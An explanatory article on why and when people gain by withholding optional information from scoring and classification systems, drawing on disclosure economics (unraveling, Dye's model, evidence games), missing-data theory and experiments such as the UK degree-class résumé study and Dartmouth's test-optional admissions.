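# Incentives for users to withhold information from AI decision systems

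## What it means to withhold information, and when it pays

Lenders, insurers and universities use statistical models to make decisions about people, and many of these models accept incomplete forms. Depending on how the model handles missing answers, a person can get a better decision by leaving a field blank. Suppose a lender adds up points and approves every applicant who reaches 100. One applicant earns 45 points for income and existing debts, which everyone must state. The form also has an optional field for a score from a second credit bureau, which the lender adds to the total. This applicant has a poor score of 40, so reporting it brings the total to 85 and the lender refuses the loan. If the applicant leaves the field blank, the lender's software fills in 60, the average among past applicants, and the lender approves the loan with a total of 105.

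The lender's model and the rules around it (the cutoff at 100, the 60 for a blank) form a decision system, which turns what the lender knows about a person into a score, a price, a decision or an answer. Each item of information the system can use is a feature. Income and debts are base features here because everyone must supply them, and the second score is an optional feature. Withholding means leaving out a feature one has, without stating anything false. The applicant withheld the second score by leaving it blank. Typing 70 instead of 40 would have been misreporting. The feature is naturally missing for applicants who have no second score because that bureau never opened a file on them.

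*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) formalizes part of this. Person $i$ in group $g_i$ submits a report $r_i$. The person is truthful if $r_i = g_i$, misreports if $r_i$ is some other group, and withholds if $r_i$ is a question mark. In this scheme, everyone has something to report. On real forms, some people leave a field blank because they have nothing to report, and their blanks look exactly like those of people hiding a bad score.

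*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a college that asks applicants for a score from at least one of two tests, the SAT and the ACT. Some applicants took only one test, while others took both and withheld the worse score. Suppose the college wants to admit applicants who took only the ACT and scored well, but reject those with a high ACT score and a low SAT score. It cannot do both, because anyone in the second group can withhold the SAT score and submit the same information as the first. In the paper's example, the rule with the fewest errors rejects everyone who submits only a high ACT score, including those who never took the SAT.

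### A test for the incentive

Whether withholding pays depends on the system and on the person, and one comparison settles it. Number the features 1 to $k$, and let $x$ stand for everything a person has. For a set $S$ of features, write $x|_S$ for the form that keeps the features in $S$ and leaves the rest blank. Let $f$ be the system's decision, scaled so that a higher number is better for the person: 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, say, or minus the premium for an insurance quote. Withholding pays if, for some $S$ that the form allows,

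$$f(x|_S) > f(x).$$

The form allows only sets $S$ that contain all the base features. For the loan applicant, treat the 45 points as one feature and the second score as another, so that $x = (45, 40)$ and $f(x) = 0$. Keeping only the first feature gives $x|_S = (45, \ast)$, where the star marks a blank, and $f(x|_S) = 1$, so the applicant does better by withholding the second score. Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier truthful when nobody has an allowed set $S$ that improves their outcome in this way.

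The test runs over whole sets of features because checking one field at a time can miss the incentive. For example, a lender might send anyone with two blanks to a simpler model built for people with short credit histories. An applicant could then get the loan by leaving out two fields, even though leaving out either one alone wouldn't help. With 20 optional features, one person has more than a million possible forms to choose from. When Krishnaswamy and colleagues used all the features in their data, they could not simulate the best omission for any of the standard methods they tested except logistic regression with typical values filled in. That model adds a separate term for each feature, as in the points system above, so a person can judge each field separately.

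### Why some gaps have to be honest

Krishnaswamy and colleagues observe that withholding is a problem only when some of the data are naturally missing. If every applicant had a second credit score, the lender could refuse all incomplete forms, so nobody would gain by leaving the field blank and nobody honest would suffer. When some people really lack the score, refusing incomplete forms shuts them out. A familiar example is immigrants who cannot get a credit card because they have no credit history. But if the lender accepts incomplete forms on easy terms, applicants with low scores can benefit by hiding them. The law may also make the field voluntary, in which case the lender cannot require an answer.

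The same authors measured how much accuracy is lost when applicants withhold information, using four public datasets of credit applications from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan. They kept four features per applicant and balanced the data so that guessing would be right about half the time. They then deleted a fifth of all values at random to simulate naturally missing data, and compared accuracy when applicants report everything they have with accuracy when they submit whichever subset serves them best. For logistic regression with missing values replaced by averages, withholding lowered accuracy from 66.3% to 58.0% on the German data and from 67.0% to 61.8% on the Taiwanese data. Accuracy on the Australian data barely changed, from 79.6% to 79.1%, because the filled-in values happened to count against applicants, who therefore generally had no reason to leave anything out.

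These applicants were simulated and knew the model perfectly, so the figures measure how exposed a model is but are little guide to how many real borrowers would take advantage. The Australian result matters as much as the German one because it shows that a standard method can avoid the problem by luck, and applying the test is the only way to know whether it has.

### Three kinds of missing data

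Statisticians classify missing data by its cause, using a scheme from a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. *Fairness and Missing Values* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the scheme with questionnaires. Answers are missing completely at random when the gaps are unrelated to the data, as when someone skips a question by accident. They are missing at random when the gaps depend only on data the analyst has. In a political poll, for example, some demographic groups may refuse to answer more often than others, whatever their answers would have been. Answers are missing not at random when the gaps depend on the missing values themselves, as when people with weak opinions skip the question about their opinion.

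The middle term misleads almost everyone at first, and even specialists have used it inconsistently. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) gives exact definitions. Let $y$ and $y^\ast$ be two versions of the full data, including the values nobody recorded, and let $m$ be a pattern of gaps. Data are missing completely at random if $P(m \mid y) = P(m \mid y^\ast)$ for every pattern and every pair of versions. They are missing at random if, for every pattern, the equality holds whenever $y$ and $y^\ast$ agree on all the values that $m$ leaves visible. Rubin's own condition was weaker because it required this only for the pattern and the visible values that actually occurred.

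The distinction matters in practice because methods for filling gaps generally assume that data are missing at random. If they are, an analysis can be sound even if it ignores why the data are missing.

Strategic omission violates the assumption. In the opening example, some people have 45 base points and a second score. Those whose second score is below 55 fail if they report it and pass if they don't, so they leave it blank. Those at 55 or above pass either way. If they report their scores, then whether a score is missing depends entirely on its value, since the lender sees the same 45 base points for everyone in the group. The data are therefore missing not at random, and a lender who realizes this may start to treat a blank as a sign of a low score.

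If the lender fills blanks with 30 instead of 60, a blank brings the total to only 75, so nobody with 45 base points can gain from one, and the same people hand in complete forms. As Krishnaswamy and colleagues put it, which data is missing "depends on the chosen classifier". Poll respondents with weak opinions will skip the question whatever regression the pollster runs afterwards, but loan applicants respond to the lender's model. A careful account of why past applicants left gaps can therefore go out of date as soon as the lender changes the model.

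A lender also cannot rule out strategic withholding by examining its records. An analyst can test whether data are missing completely at random, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rejected that hypothesis for all three of the well-known datasets they examined. But no test on the data alone can show whether the gaps depend only on recorded values or also on the missing values themselves, because the missing values are needed to tell. Even if past gaps were random, applicants could still withhold information strategically once a model is in use. In the credit experiments, the gaps in the training data were completely random by construction, and strategic gaps appeared only when applicants faced the finished model.

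### Three motives

The loan applicant wants a better decision from a lender with different interests. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues see the same behavior in university admissions, job applications and dating apps, and add that people may omit an answer because they expect a truthful one to lead to discrimination. Someone who fears discrimination has the same incentive as the loan applicant, though few would judge the two alike.

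People can also gain by withholding information from a system designed to serve their interests. *The Model Selection Curse* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2018) distinguishes this case from an ordinary conflict of interest. It shows that even a program designed only to predict what a user would like can serve the user better when the user hides a trait, because of how the program selects its variables. The paper's example is deleting a browser cookie, which falls between withholding and misreporting because the website may treat the missing cookie as a sign that the visit never happened.

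Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a model to screen for obstructive sleep apnea, once with patients' sex and age group and once without. The extra information cut the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60, who would have done better withholding it and using the general model. With 123 women in the group, the difference is about three people. This small effect was measured in training data, though it also appeared in test data. A patient can't tell in advance which answer will be right for her, so the test for withholding here has to be whether it leads to fewer errors on average among people like her. Disclosure can affect newer systems too. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a short biography mentioning a mental health condition can shift how AI agents behave.

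The remaining motive is fear of what someone may do with the information later, which is unrelated to the decision at hand. Survey participants in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) disagreed, on average, that their chats would stay private. Some respondents in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people and health advice, hesitated to tell a chatbot their identity, and one feared that the data could end up in the wrong hands. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), women in states with restrictive abortion laws worried more than others about asking chatbots about abortion, mainly because they feared prosecution. Such fears have some basis, since Racovsky (2026), in *ChatGPT como testigo*, reports a Washington Post count of at least 12 US court cases in two years that drew on chatbot histories.

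A person with this fear may withhold even when $f(x)$ is larger than $f(x|_S)$, because the gain from disclosing, $f(x) - f(x|_S)$, may not outweigh the harm they expect from later use. A truthful classifier keeps that gain from falling below zero but doesn't ensure that it is large enough. Suriyakumar and colleagues concede that even under their own conditions, people may withhold a trait because the improvement is too small to be worth disclosing it. An operator who sees many blanks therefore cannot conclude that the model rewards withholding.

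### How withholding differs from changing one's features

Most research on people who adapt to a model studies how they change their features, not how they withhold them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children do better at school when their parents own many books. If a school used the number of books to select students, parents could buy books and never read them. In the formal version, a decision-maker publishes a classifier, and a person with features $x$ may then change them to $y$ at a cost $c(x, y)$. Acceptance is worth $+1$ to the person and rejection $-1$, so a person who would be rejected makes the change whenever some accepted $y$ costs less than 2, the gain from being accepted instead of rejected.

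Withholding is an extreme case of this scheme, in which moving from $x$ to any permitted $x|_S$ costs nothing and moving anywhere else is impossible. The applicant with a 40 can show the 40 or a blank, but not a 70. This limits what people can do, but it also takes away one of the decision maker's defenses. A school can raise the number of books it looks for until buying them is no longer worth the money. A lender can't deter withholding by raising its threshold, because leaving a blank still costs nothing, so it has to change how it treats blanks.

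*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes changing one's features to game a system from changing them through real improvement, such as studying harder to get into a school. Withholding information brings no such improvement, since the applicant who leaves out the 40 is exactly as likely to repay as before.

Both lines of work usually assume that people know the model, though few borrowers do. Keeping the model secret is still weak protection, because details leak, as Hardt and colleagues point out, and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. Users also need no expertise to test whether withholding helps. For example, they can delete a cookie and see whether their recommendations improve.

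Hiding the model can even hurt the party that hides it. Shao (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, analyzed people who cannot see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. The decision-maker's mistakes grew by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ describes how people's memory of past classifiers fades, or by a factor equal to the largest number of different cases that people can make look identical. The theorem covers altered features in general, but blanks seem likely to make the second factor large, because a form with 45 points and an empty field could come from an applicant with any second score.

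## What silence reveals, and how well people use it

A lender who suspects that applicants hide poor scores can treat every missing score as a bad sign. If applicants expect this, those with fairly good scores have a reason to report them, which makes the remaining blanks look even worse. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that everyone except those with the worst possible score will disclose, and that the lender will treat silence no better than the worst possible report. Economists call this result unraveling. The standard sources are two papers from 1981, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom.

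### The unraveling argument

Suppose a buyer faces sellers whose goods are worth 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, with equal numbers at each level. Each seller has a certificate of the value and can show it or keep quiet. The buyer pays the certified value to sellers who show their certificates, and pays the rest the average value of the goods whose sellers keep quiet. If everyone keeps quiet, that average is 60, so the sellers at 80 and 100 do better by showing their certificates. Their disclosure lowers the average among the rest to 40, which gives the sellers at 60 a reason to disclose too.

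| Sellers still silent | Price for silence | Who now gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | nobody |

Buyers and sellers who can follow the argument go straight to the last row, without any time having to pass. There, the seller at 20 gets 20 whether or not they disclose, and nobody gains by withholding. A government would then not need to make certificates compulsory.

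The argument rests on five premises: showing a certificate costs nothing; nobody can forge one; every seller wants to look as good as possible; every seller has a certificate, and the buyer knows it; and the buyer thinks about which sellers keep quiet, and sellers expect this. Later papers dropped these premises one at a time, and *Failure of unravelling theory* (Lane and Zhou, 2022) lists many of the results.

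Jovanovic (1982) assumed that disclosure is costly and found that only sellers above some threshold disclose. If showing a certificate cost 15 in the example, the seller at 40 would keep 25 by disclosing but receive 30 by staying silent, and so would prefer silence. The chain would stop there, with the sellers at 20 and 40 both silent.

If certificates were easy to forge, every seller would claim 100 and the buyer would learn nothing. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that claims nobody can check may still carry some information, but only when the two sides' interests partly overlap. The theory of unraveling therefore covers withholding but not misreporting.

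People do not always want the other side to know the truth. A customer who proves exactly how much a product is worth to her may be charged that full amount. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyzes cases like this, in which the person with the evidence does not prefer full disclosure to keeping the receiver uninformed. In these cases, theory no longer predicts a single outcome. The possible payoffs are almost exactly those that a neutral designer could produce by choosing in advance what the receiver learns. In some outcomes, the person with the evidence does worse than if she had none.

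The simple unraveling argument also assumes that the buyer meets one seller, once, and knows nothing else about that seller. According to Lane and Zhou's survey, unraveling can fail when sellers compete (Board), when disclosing today obliges a seller to keep disclosing (Grubb), or when buyers already have different expectations of different sellers (Harbaugh and To). But the two premises that matter most for a decision system are that everyone has the evidence and that the receiver draws the inference from silence.

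### When some people have nothing to show

Ronald Dye's 1985 model drops the assumption that everyone has evidence. Dye studied company managers who may or may not have news about their firm, but the same reasoning applies to loan applicants who may or may not have a second credit score. When someone discloses nothing, the receiver cannot tell whether that person is withholding information or has none.

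Suppose people's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of the people, chosen at random, have no evidence of their value. The receiver pays each person the average value of everyone who shows the same thing. Let $t$ be the payment for silence. People who have evidence show it if their value is above $t$ and hide it if it is below.

The non-disclosers are then a mixture. People without evidence make up $\tfrac12$ of the population and have an average value of $\tfrac12$. People who hide make up $\tfrac{t}{2}$ of the population, and their average value is also $\tfrac{t}{2}$, because they are spread evenly between 0 and $t$. The payment for silence has to equal the average value of the whole group:

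$$t=\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac t2\cdot\tfrac t2}{\tfrac12+\tfrac t2}=\frac{1+t^2}{2(1+t)}.$$

Multiplying out gives $2t+2t^2=1+t^2$, or $t^2+2t-1=0$. The positive solution is $t=\sqrt2-1\approx0.414$.

About 41% of the people with evidence hide it, and they gain by doing so even though the receiver makes no mistake. The hiders are worth 0.207 on average but receive 0.414. People without evidence lose, because they are worth 0.5 on average and receive the same 0.414. The hiders' total gain equals the others' total loss, at about 0.043 per person averaged over the whole population.

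If the share without evidence is $q$ instead of one half, the same algebra gives

$$t=\frac{\sqrt q}{1+\sqrt q}.$$

As $q$ shrinks to zero, so does $t$, and unraveling returns, but slowly. When only 1% of people lack evidence, $t$ is still about 0.09, so about nine people hide evidence for every person who has none. A lender therefore can't conclude that few applicants are hiding scores just because few naturally lack them.

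### Whether it helps to announce the rule first

Dye's receiver looks at the evidence and then decides. The operator of a decision system usually fixes a rule first, and people then respond to it. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016) proved in *Evidence Games* that committing to a rule in advance gives the receiver no advantage in a broad class of disclosure problems, although such commitment helps in many other games.

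Their example is a professor negotiating a salary with a dean, who wants to pay what the professor is worth. With probability 50% the professor has no evidence and is worth 60. With probability 25% there is good evidence and a value of 90, and with probability 25% there is bad evidence and a value of 30. A professor with bad evidence hides it. If the dean decides after hearing the professor, good evidence earns 90 and silence earns the average of the two silent types, which is

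$$\frac{0.5\times60+0.25\times30}{0.75}=50.$$

Now suppose the dean announces a salary scale beforehand. To get professors to reveal bad evidence, the dean must pay at least as much for it as for silence. But a professor with bad evidence is worth 30 and one with no evidence is worth 60, so paying more for bad evidence than for silence would move at least one salary further from what the professor is worth. The dean therefore does best by paying both the same, and the best common salary is again 50. If the dean instead promised 60 for silence, because that is what professors without evidence are worth, those with bad evidence would stay silent and receive 60 too. The expected error, measured as squared distance from the right salary, would rise from 150 to 225.

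The general theorem makes several assumptions. Everyone wants the highest possible reward, whatever their evidence. The receiver has one ideal reward for any mixture of types and is worse off the further the actual reward is from it, in either direction. People can always show all their evidence, and can also pass for anyone who has less. Rewards are fixed, not lotteries. The theorem also assumes what the paper calls truth-leaning, which means that people tell the whole truth when they would gain nothing by holding back, and that there is a tiny chance they tell it even when they would gain.

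Truth-leaning is needed because disclosure games can have several equilibria, some of them odd. In a variant of the example, professors with only good evidence are worth 102, while a few have both good and bad evidence and are worth 42. In one equilibrium, no professor shows anything and the dean pays everyone 60. This equilibrium holds because the dean would suspect that anyone who showed good evidence was hiding bad evidence. If there is a tiny chance that a professor with only good evidence shows it anyway, that suspicion is no longer reasonable and the equilibrium disappears. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) reaches the same outcome by ruling out equilibria in which some group of types could gain by jointly changing what they show, so the result depends less on a taste for honesty.

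A salary can take any value, but a loan decision is often yes or no. Glazer and Rubinstein had earlier studied yes-or-no decisions and found that at least one equilibrium matches the best rule a receiver could commit to. Other equilibria may not match it, so the guarantee is weaker than for salaries.

Hart and colleagues also apply their theorem to courts, and argue that judges and juries should be free to draw conclusions from a defendant's silence. This conclusion follows if the only aim is to fit the punishment to the crime. The theorem does not account for other reasons to protect silence, such as fear of how the police will use an answer.

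Osun and Ozbay tested the theorem in the laboratory in *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment* and found that, contrary to its prediction, commitment changed the outcome. It raised the rewards of the people with evidence and made the receivers' judgments more accurate. Osun and Ozbay attribute this to an aversion to lying. Some people will show bad evidence even if it lowers their reward somewhat, and a receiver who can commit to a scale in advance can make use of this.

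### Models that do not draw the inference

A model trained on honest data and not retrained afterwards behaves like a receiver who ignores the reasons for silence. Suppose the training data come from Dye's population at a time when nobody had a reason to hide anything. Every blank then belongs to someone without evidence, and these people are worth 0.5 on average, so a model that values a blank at 0.5 has learned the data correctly.

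When the model goes into use, everyone with evidence below 0.5 hides it. The non-disclosers now include a quarter of the population with an average value of 0.25, alongside the half with no evidence. Their average value is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.5+0.25\times0.25}{0.75}\approx0.417,$$

but the model still pays 0.5. More people hide than in Dye's equilibrium, and they gain more from it. This time the operator pays, and the people without evidence get what they are worth.

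The operator loses by giving a blank the wrong value. Fixing the rule in advance causes no loss in itself, by the theorem of Hart and colleagues, and an operator who anticipated the response would set the value at 0.414. The same problem arises whether the model fills gaps with an average or treats a blank as a feature, because either way it learned what a blank means from people who had no reason to leave one.

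A model may not be as naive as the naive receiver in this comparison. If past applicants already hid bad scores, the model will learn from the training data to mark blanks down somewhat. In this example, a single round of retraining on the new blanks would also bring their value to 0.417, almost exactly Dye's figure. But retraining requires the operator to learn the true value of people who left blanks, and a lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

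### How people treat the silence of others

Human receivers are often no more suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, ran a simple laboratory game in which one player had private information and could reveal it to another, who then had to act on it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and on average they correctly predicted how receivers would respond. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence. Their stated beliefs matched their behavior, so they did expect the withheld information to be better than it was.

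In the same experiments, behavior moved toward unraveling when players got clear feedback between rounds, and Lane and Zhou cite three other laboratory studies in which repetition had the same effect. One might therefore expect experienced professionals to do better than students in a laboratory.

Lane and Zhou tested this on employers. British universities award degrees in four main classes: first, upper second, lower second and third. Between May 2019 and September 2021, the researchers sent 12,301 applications from 22 invented graduates to real job advertisements on Monster.co.uk, avoiding those that set a minimum class. Each résumé listed one of the four classes, chosen at random, or stated only that the applicant had graduated. If employers reasoned according to the theory, they would treat an unstated class as a third.

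| Degree class on the résumé | Positive responses |
|---|---|
| First | 15.0% |
| Upper second | 13.1% |
| Not stated | 12.6% |
| Lower second | 11.3% |
| Third | 10.3% |

Leaving out their degree class raised applicants' odds of a positive response by about a quarter compared with disclosing a third-class degree, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.022). Applicants with an upper second did slightly better than those who left out their class, but not significantly so, and even the advantage of a first was borderline (p = 0.079). A graduate with a third is clearly better off leaving it out, at least for getting an interview, but the experiment could not follow applicants as far as a job offer.

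The researchers assigned the classes at random, so the result doesn't depend on what sort of person keeps quiet. Earlier studies of real markets found much the same thing, but without random assignment. For example, films that studios released without showing them to critics first did better at the box office than films of similar quality with reviews, and used cars whose sellers said nothing about rust sold better than those whose sellers admitted to it. The films and cars being compared may have differed in other ways too.

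Employers may still have inferred something from the silence. About 76% of British students were graduating with an upper second or better at the time, so an employer who rated an applicant who left out their degree class slightly below one with an upper second may have been assuming a below-average degree. The estimates are too imprecise to tell. Some employers may not have noticed the omission. Of the 2,421 applications with no class stated, only one led an employer to ask for it in the first reply, though employers often asked about other things, such as where the applicant lived.

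The researchers also checked whether software could explain the result. They gave nine AI résumé-rating tools two versions of the same résumé, one listing a third-class degree and one with no degree class. Every tool gave both versions the same score. Leaving out a third therefore neither helped nor hurt applicants, so they had no reason to hide it from these tools. The tests date from 2022 and are little guide to how newer screening tools treat missing information.

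### How well people choose what to hide

People can exploit a system that ignores silence, but they have to work out what to leave out. *Strategic Information Disclosure to Classification Algorithms* (Hagenbach and Salas, 2025) tested whether they can. Its 970 subjects answered six questions about themselves, giving their gender and saying whether they had children, were married or living with a partner, listened to more than three hours of music a week, preferred chocolate or vanilla ice cream, and favored nuclear power. Each then played four rounds against a classifier that tried to guess one of the answers, called the target. Subjects could show or hide each of their six answers but not change any.

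The classifier was a Naive Bayes model trained on 505 other people. Write $x_j$ for the subject's true answer to the target question and $D$ for the set of answers the subject shows. As long as $D$ is not empty, the model's probability for the true answer is

$$P(x_j\mid D)=\frac{P(x_j)\prod_{x_i\in D}P(x_i\mid x_j)}{P(D)}.$$

The naive Bayes model starts from how common the target answer was among the 505 people, then adjusts for each visible answer according to how often it occurred with the target answer. It is "naive" because it treats the other answers as unrelated to each other once the target is known. Hidden answers do not affect its prediction, so it is a good stand-in for the fixed model above.

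Subjects began each round with £3.20. They lost 20 pence for every answer they hid, plus £2 multiplied by the probability the classifier gave to their true answer. Hiding the target was always worth the 20 pence. No other answer predicted musical habits or taste in ice cream, so for those targets the best choice was to hide only the target.

Marriage was harder because it went together with having children, with a correlation of 0.47. The best choice here depended on whether the subject was what Hagenbach and Salas call common or uncommon. A married parent is common, and showing the children helps the classifier guess the marriage. An unmarried parent is uncommon, and showing the children leads the classifier to the wrong answer. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If half of all people are married and half have children, a correlation of 0.47 means that 73.5% of parents are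 married. Subjects who hide their marital status would then end the round with these amounts:

| | Show the children | Hide the children |
|---|---|---|
| Married parent (common) | £1.53 | £1.80 |
| Unmarried parent (uncommon) | £2.47 | £1.80 |

The same rule applied to nuclear power, which men favored more often than women did. Men who favored it and women who opposed it were common and should have hidden their gender. Women who favored it and men who opposed it should have revealed theirs.

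Subjects understood the basic task and hid the target in 80% of rounds, but they made the best choice in only 34% of rounds. Half of the subjects had read an extra explanation, which said that the classifier looked for correlations and had learned them from about 500 people. These subjects made the best choice in 31% of rounds, compared with 37% for the others, although Hagenbach and Salas had expected the explanation to help.

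The explanation worsened choices mainly for the easy targets. The share of best choices fell from 50% to 37% for ice cream and from 43% to 32% for music. Once subjects learned that the classifier used correlations, they looked for them, saw some that did not exist, and paid to hide harmless answers. The explanation made no significant difference for marriage, where about 80% of subjects knew of the link with children without it.

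For nuclear power, the explanation taught many people that gender mattered but not which way. The share who named gender as the related question rose from 21% to 32%, and the share who hid their gender rose from 30% to 41%. Common and uncommon subjects both hid their gender more often, although this helped only the common ones. Without the explanation, 48% of uncommon subjects had made the best choice, compared with 8% of common subjects. This difference is little evidence of skill, because the best choice for uncommon subjects was to hide only the target, which many people did anyway.

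Some subjects did see how to mislead the classifier. When the target was marriage and there was no explanation, 34% of uncommon subjects hid only their marital status, as did 15% of common subjects, for whom it was a mistake. If 15% is the share who do this without much thought, then about 20% of uncommon subjects did it because they understood that disclosing their children would mislead the classifier.

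The overall figure of 34% understates how well people did, because it counts small losses the same as large ones. By the same rough calculation, a common subject who failed to hide gender in the nuclear power round lost only about 9 pence, whereas an uncommon subject who hid it lost about 49. Subjects also got no feedback between rounds, though they still improved a little with practice. Their aim was to keep a fact private, while someone applying for a loan wants a better decision and usually knows which answers look bad.

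Bó, Chen and Hakimov (2023) gave people a questionnaire whose answers determined the price they would pay. The subjects could lie, so the study is about misreporting, but working out which answers to change is similar to working out which to withhold. According to Hagenbach and Salas's summary, people changed their answers effectively only when the link between an answer and the price was direct and obvious. An applicant can easily see that a poor credit score is worth hiding, but few are likely to find the best combination of 20 optional fields to leave blank.

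### Test scores that applicants should have sent

People can misjudge what to withhold even when the information is a single number and higher is clearly better. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American colleges stopped requiring scores from the SAT or ACT admission tests and let applicants decide whether to send them. In *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025) studied this policy at Dartmouth College, where 46% of applicants chose not to have their scores considered.

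Applicants could look up the scores of Dartmouth's enrolled students. The median was 1520 out of 1600, and a quarter of students scored below 1440. A score of 1400 looks weak by that standard, and only about half of the applicants who scored between 1400 and 1440 submitted their scores. The share was about the same for applicants from rich and poor backgrounds. But the admissions office judged scores in context. In the years when everyone had to send a score, less advantaged applicants in this range had an 8.0% chance of admission, compared with 3.8% for the others. The study counts applicants as less advantaged if they were the first in their family to go to college, came from one of the country's most challenged high schools, or lived in a neighborhood with below-median income.

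The researchers could see some of the withheld scores. About 5,000 of the 26,000 applicants who withheld had sent their scores to Dartmouth when they took the test and later asked the college not to use them. These scores stayed on file, though admissions officers never saw them. The researchers weighted this group to represent everyone who withheld, assuming that scores were distributed as they had been when the test was compulsory.

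Among less advantaged applicants with scores of 1420 or more, those who submitted their scores had a 10.2% chance of admission, compared with 2.9% for those who withheld them. The difference was much smaller for applicants from more familiar backgrounds. For example, among applicants with scores between 1450 and 1490 who were not the first in their family to go to college, the chances were 3.6% for those who submitted and 2.6% for those who withheld. Sacerdote and colleagues think the admissions office could judge these applicants from their school records because it knew their schools. Applicants with scores below 1420 did slightly better by withholding, whatever their background.

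These comparisons are observational. Applicants who submitted their scores may have been stronger in other ways, and the number of applicants grew by about 35% between the two periods, which could have changed the distribution of scores. But if submitters were simply stronger, a similar gap should have appeared among the more advantaged applicants. The size of the effect is uncertain, but these factors are unlikely to explain all of it.

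In Dye's model, everyone who hides evidence gains by it. The Dartmouth case adds applicants who hide it by mistake. When strong applicants do this, they raise the average quality of the silent group, which protects the weak applicants in it. Sacerdote and colleagues suggest that lower-scoring disadvantaged applicants were among those who benefited. Conlin and Dickert-Conlin (2017) had likewise found that withholding a poor SAT score improved a college applicant's chance of admission.

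Dartmouth has since made test scores compulsory again, arguing that they help it admit a more diverse range of students. It had made them optional when the pandemic closed testing centers and some applicants could not get a score. Once the centers reopened, the college could require scores without excluding as many applicants who had none.

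## How the treatment of missing data rewards omission

A scoring model cannot do arithmetic on an empty field, so its builder must decide how to treat a blank. The lender in the opening example used the average score of past applicants. Several other rules are common, and each gives different people a reason to leave the field empty.

### Filling the gap with an estimate

Filling a missing value with an estimate is called imputation, and the simplest estimate is the average. *Data Language Models* (2026) describes this as the standard response in industry. Take a small scorecard, a logistic regression that estimates an applicant's probability of default $p$ from two features:

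$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=0.2+0.02\,d-0.05\,s.$$

Here $d$ is the percentage of income that goes to existing debts, and $s$ is an optional second credit score, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages 60. The lender approves anyone whose estimated probability of default is below 10%. For applicants who spend 20% of their income on debts, the formula gives these estimates:

| Second score | Default estimate if reported | Default estimate if left blank | Effect of the blank |
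|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 19.8% | 8.3% | refusal becomes approval |
| 50 | 13.0% | 8.3% | refusal becomes approval |
| 60 | 8.3% | 8.3% | none |
| 70 | 5.2% | 8.3% | higher estimate, still approved |
| 80 | 3.2% | 8.3% | higher estimate, still approved |

Leaving the score blank changes an applicant's estimated log-odds of default by $0.05(s-60)$, where $s$ is their actual score, so the estimate falls for everyone below the average of 60. If the lender only approves or refuses, only applicants scoring below 56 gain, because their estimated risk would otherwise be above the 10% cutoff. If the lender also sets the interest rate by risk, everyone below 60 gains.

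When the answer to a categorical question is missing, software usually fills in the most common answer, called the mode. If 95% of applicants have never gone bankrupt, a blank in the bankruptcy field counts as "never", so every applicant with a bankruptcy does better by skipping the question.

A more careful method predicts the missing value from the other features. Suppose people with heavier debts tend to have lower scores, so the software fills in $80-d$, where $d$ is debt as a percentage of income. An applicant with a score of 50 still gains by leaving it blank if their debts are 20% of income, because the software fills in 60, but now loses if their debts are 40%, because it fills in 40. Applicants gain when their score is worse than their other features suggest.

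When software fills in a missing score with a prediction from the applicant's other features, about half of all applicants can still gain by withholding the score. If the prediction has a correlation of 0.5 with the actual score, actual scores vary around it by 87% as much as around the average, so the typical gain is only slightly smaller than when the software fills in the average. Prediction can also create new opportunities to gain from omission when several features are optional. Someone with scores of 85 and 30 from two credit bureaus can leave out the 30, and the software will estimate it from the 85.

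Language models can also predict missing values. In *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026), they did well on public datasets but less well on private ones, the kind a lender has. Better predictions would not remove the incentive to withhold information, since some people's true values will always be worse than the predicted ones.

### Giving the blank a meaning of its own

A missing-value indicator is an extra feature that equals 1 when a field is blank, so the model can learn from past data how people with blanks turned out. If past applicants with debts at 20% of income and no second score defaulted 6% of the time, the model would treat a blank like a score of 67, which makes withholding more attractive than it was under the average of 60. If they had defaulted 15% of the time, the model would treat a blank like a score of about 47. Nobody in this debt group could then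 get a loan by hiding a score, but the lender would also refuse everyone in the group who had no second score to report.

Missing-data indicators are popular because they often improve predictions. In intensive care, for example, a missing test often means that the doctor saw no reason to order it (Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, 2025, *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*). The gap is informative, and the patient did not choose it. But a loan applicant who learns how the system treats a blank field can leave it blank on purpose when that improves their chances.

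Some systems train a separate model for each set of available features. An applicant who leaves out a field is then scored by a different model, and benefits from withholding whenever that model gives a more favorable result. With three optional features there are eight models. Someone who has all three features can pick the most favorable of the eight, while someone who has none of them gets only one. Each model also has some estimation error, and people will tend to pick one that errs in their favor. If the errors were independent and equally large, the most favorable of the eight would be off by about 1.4 standard deviations on average.

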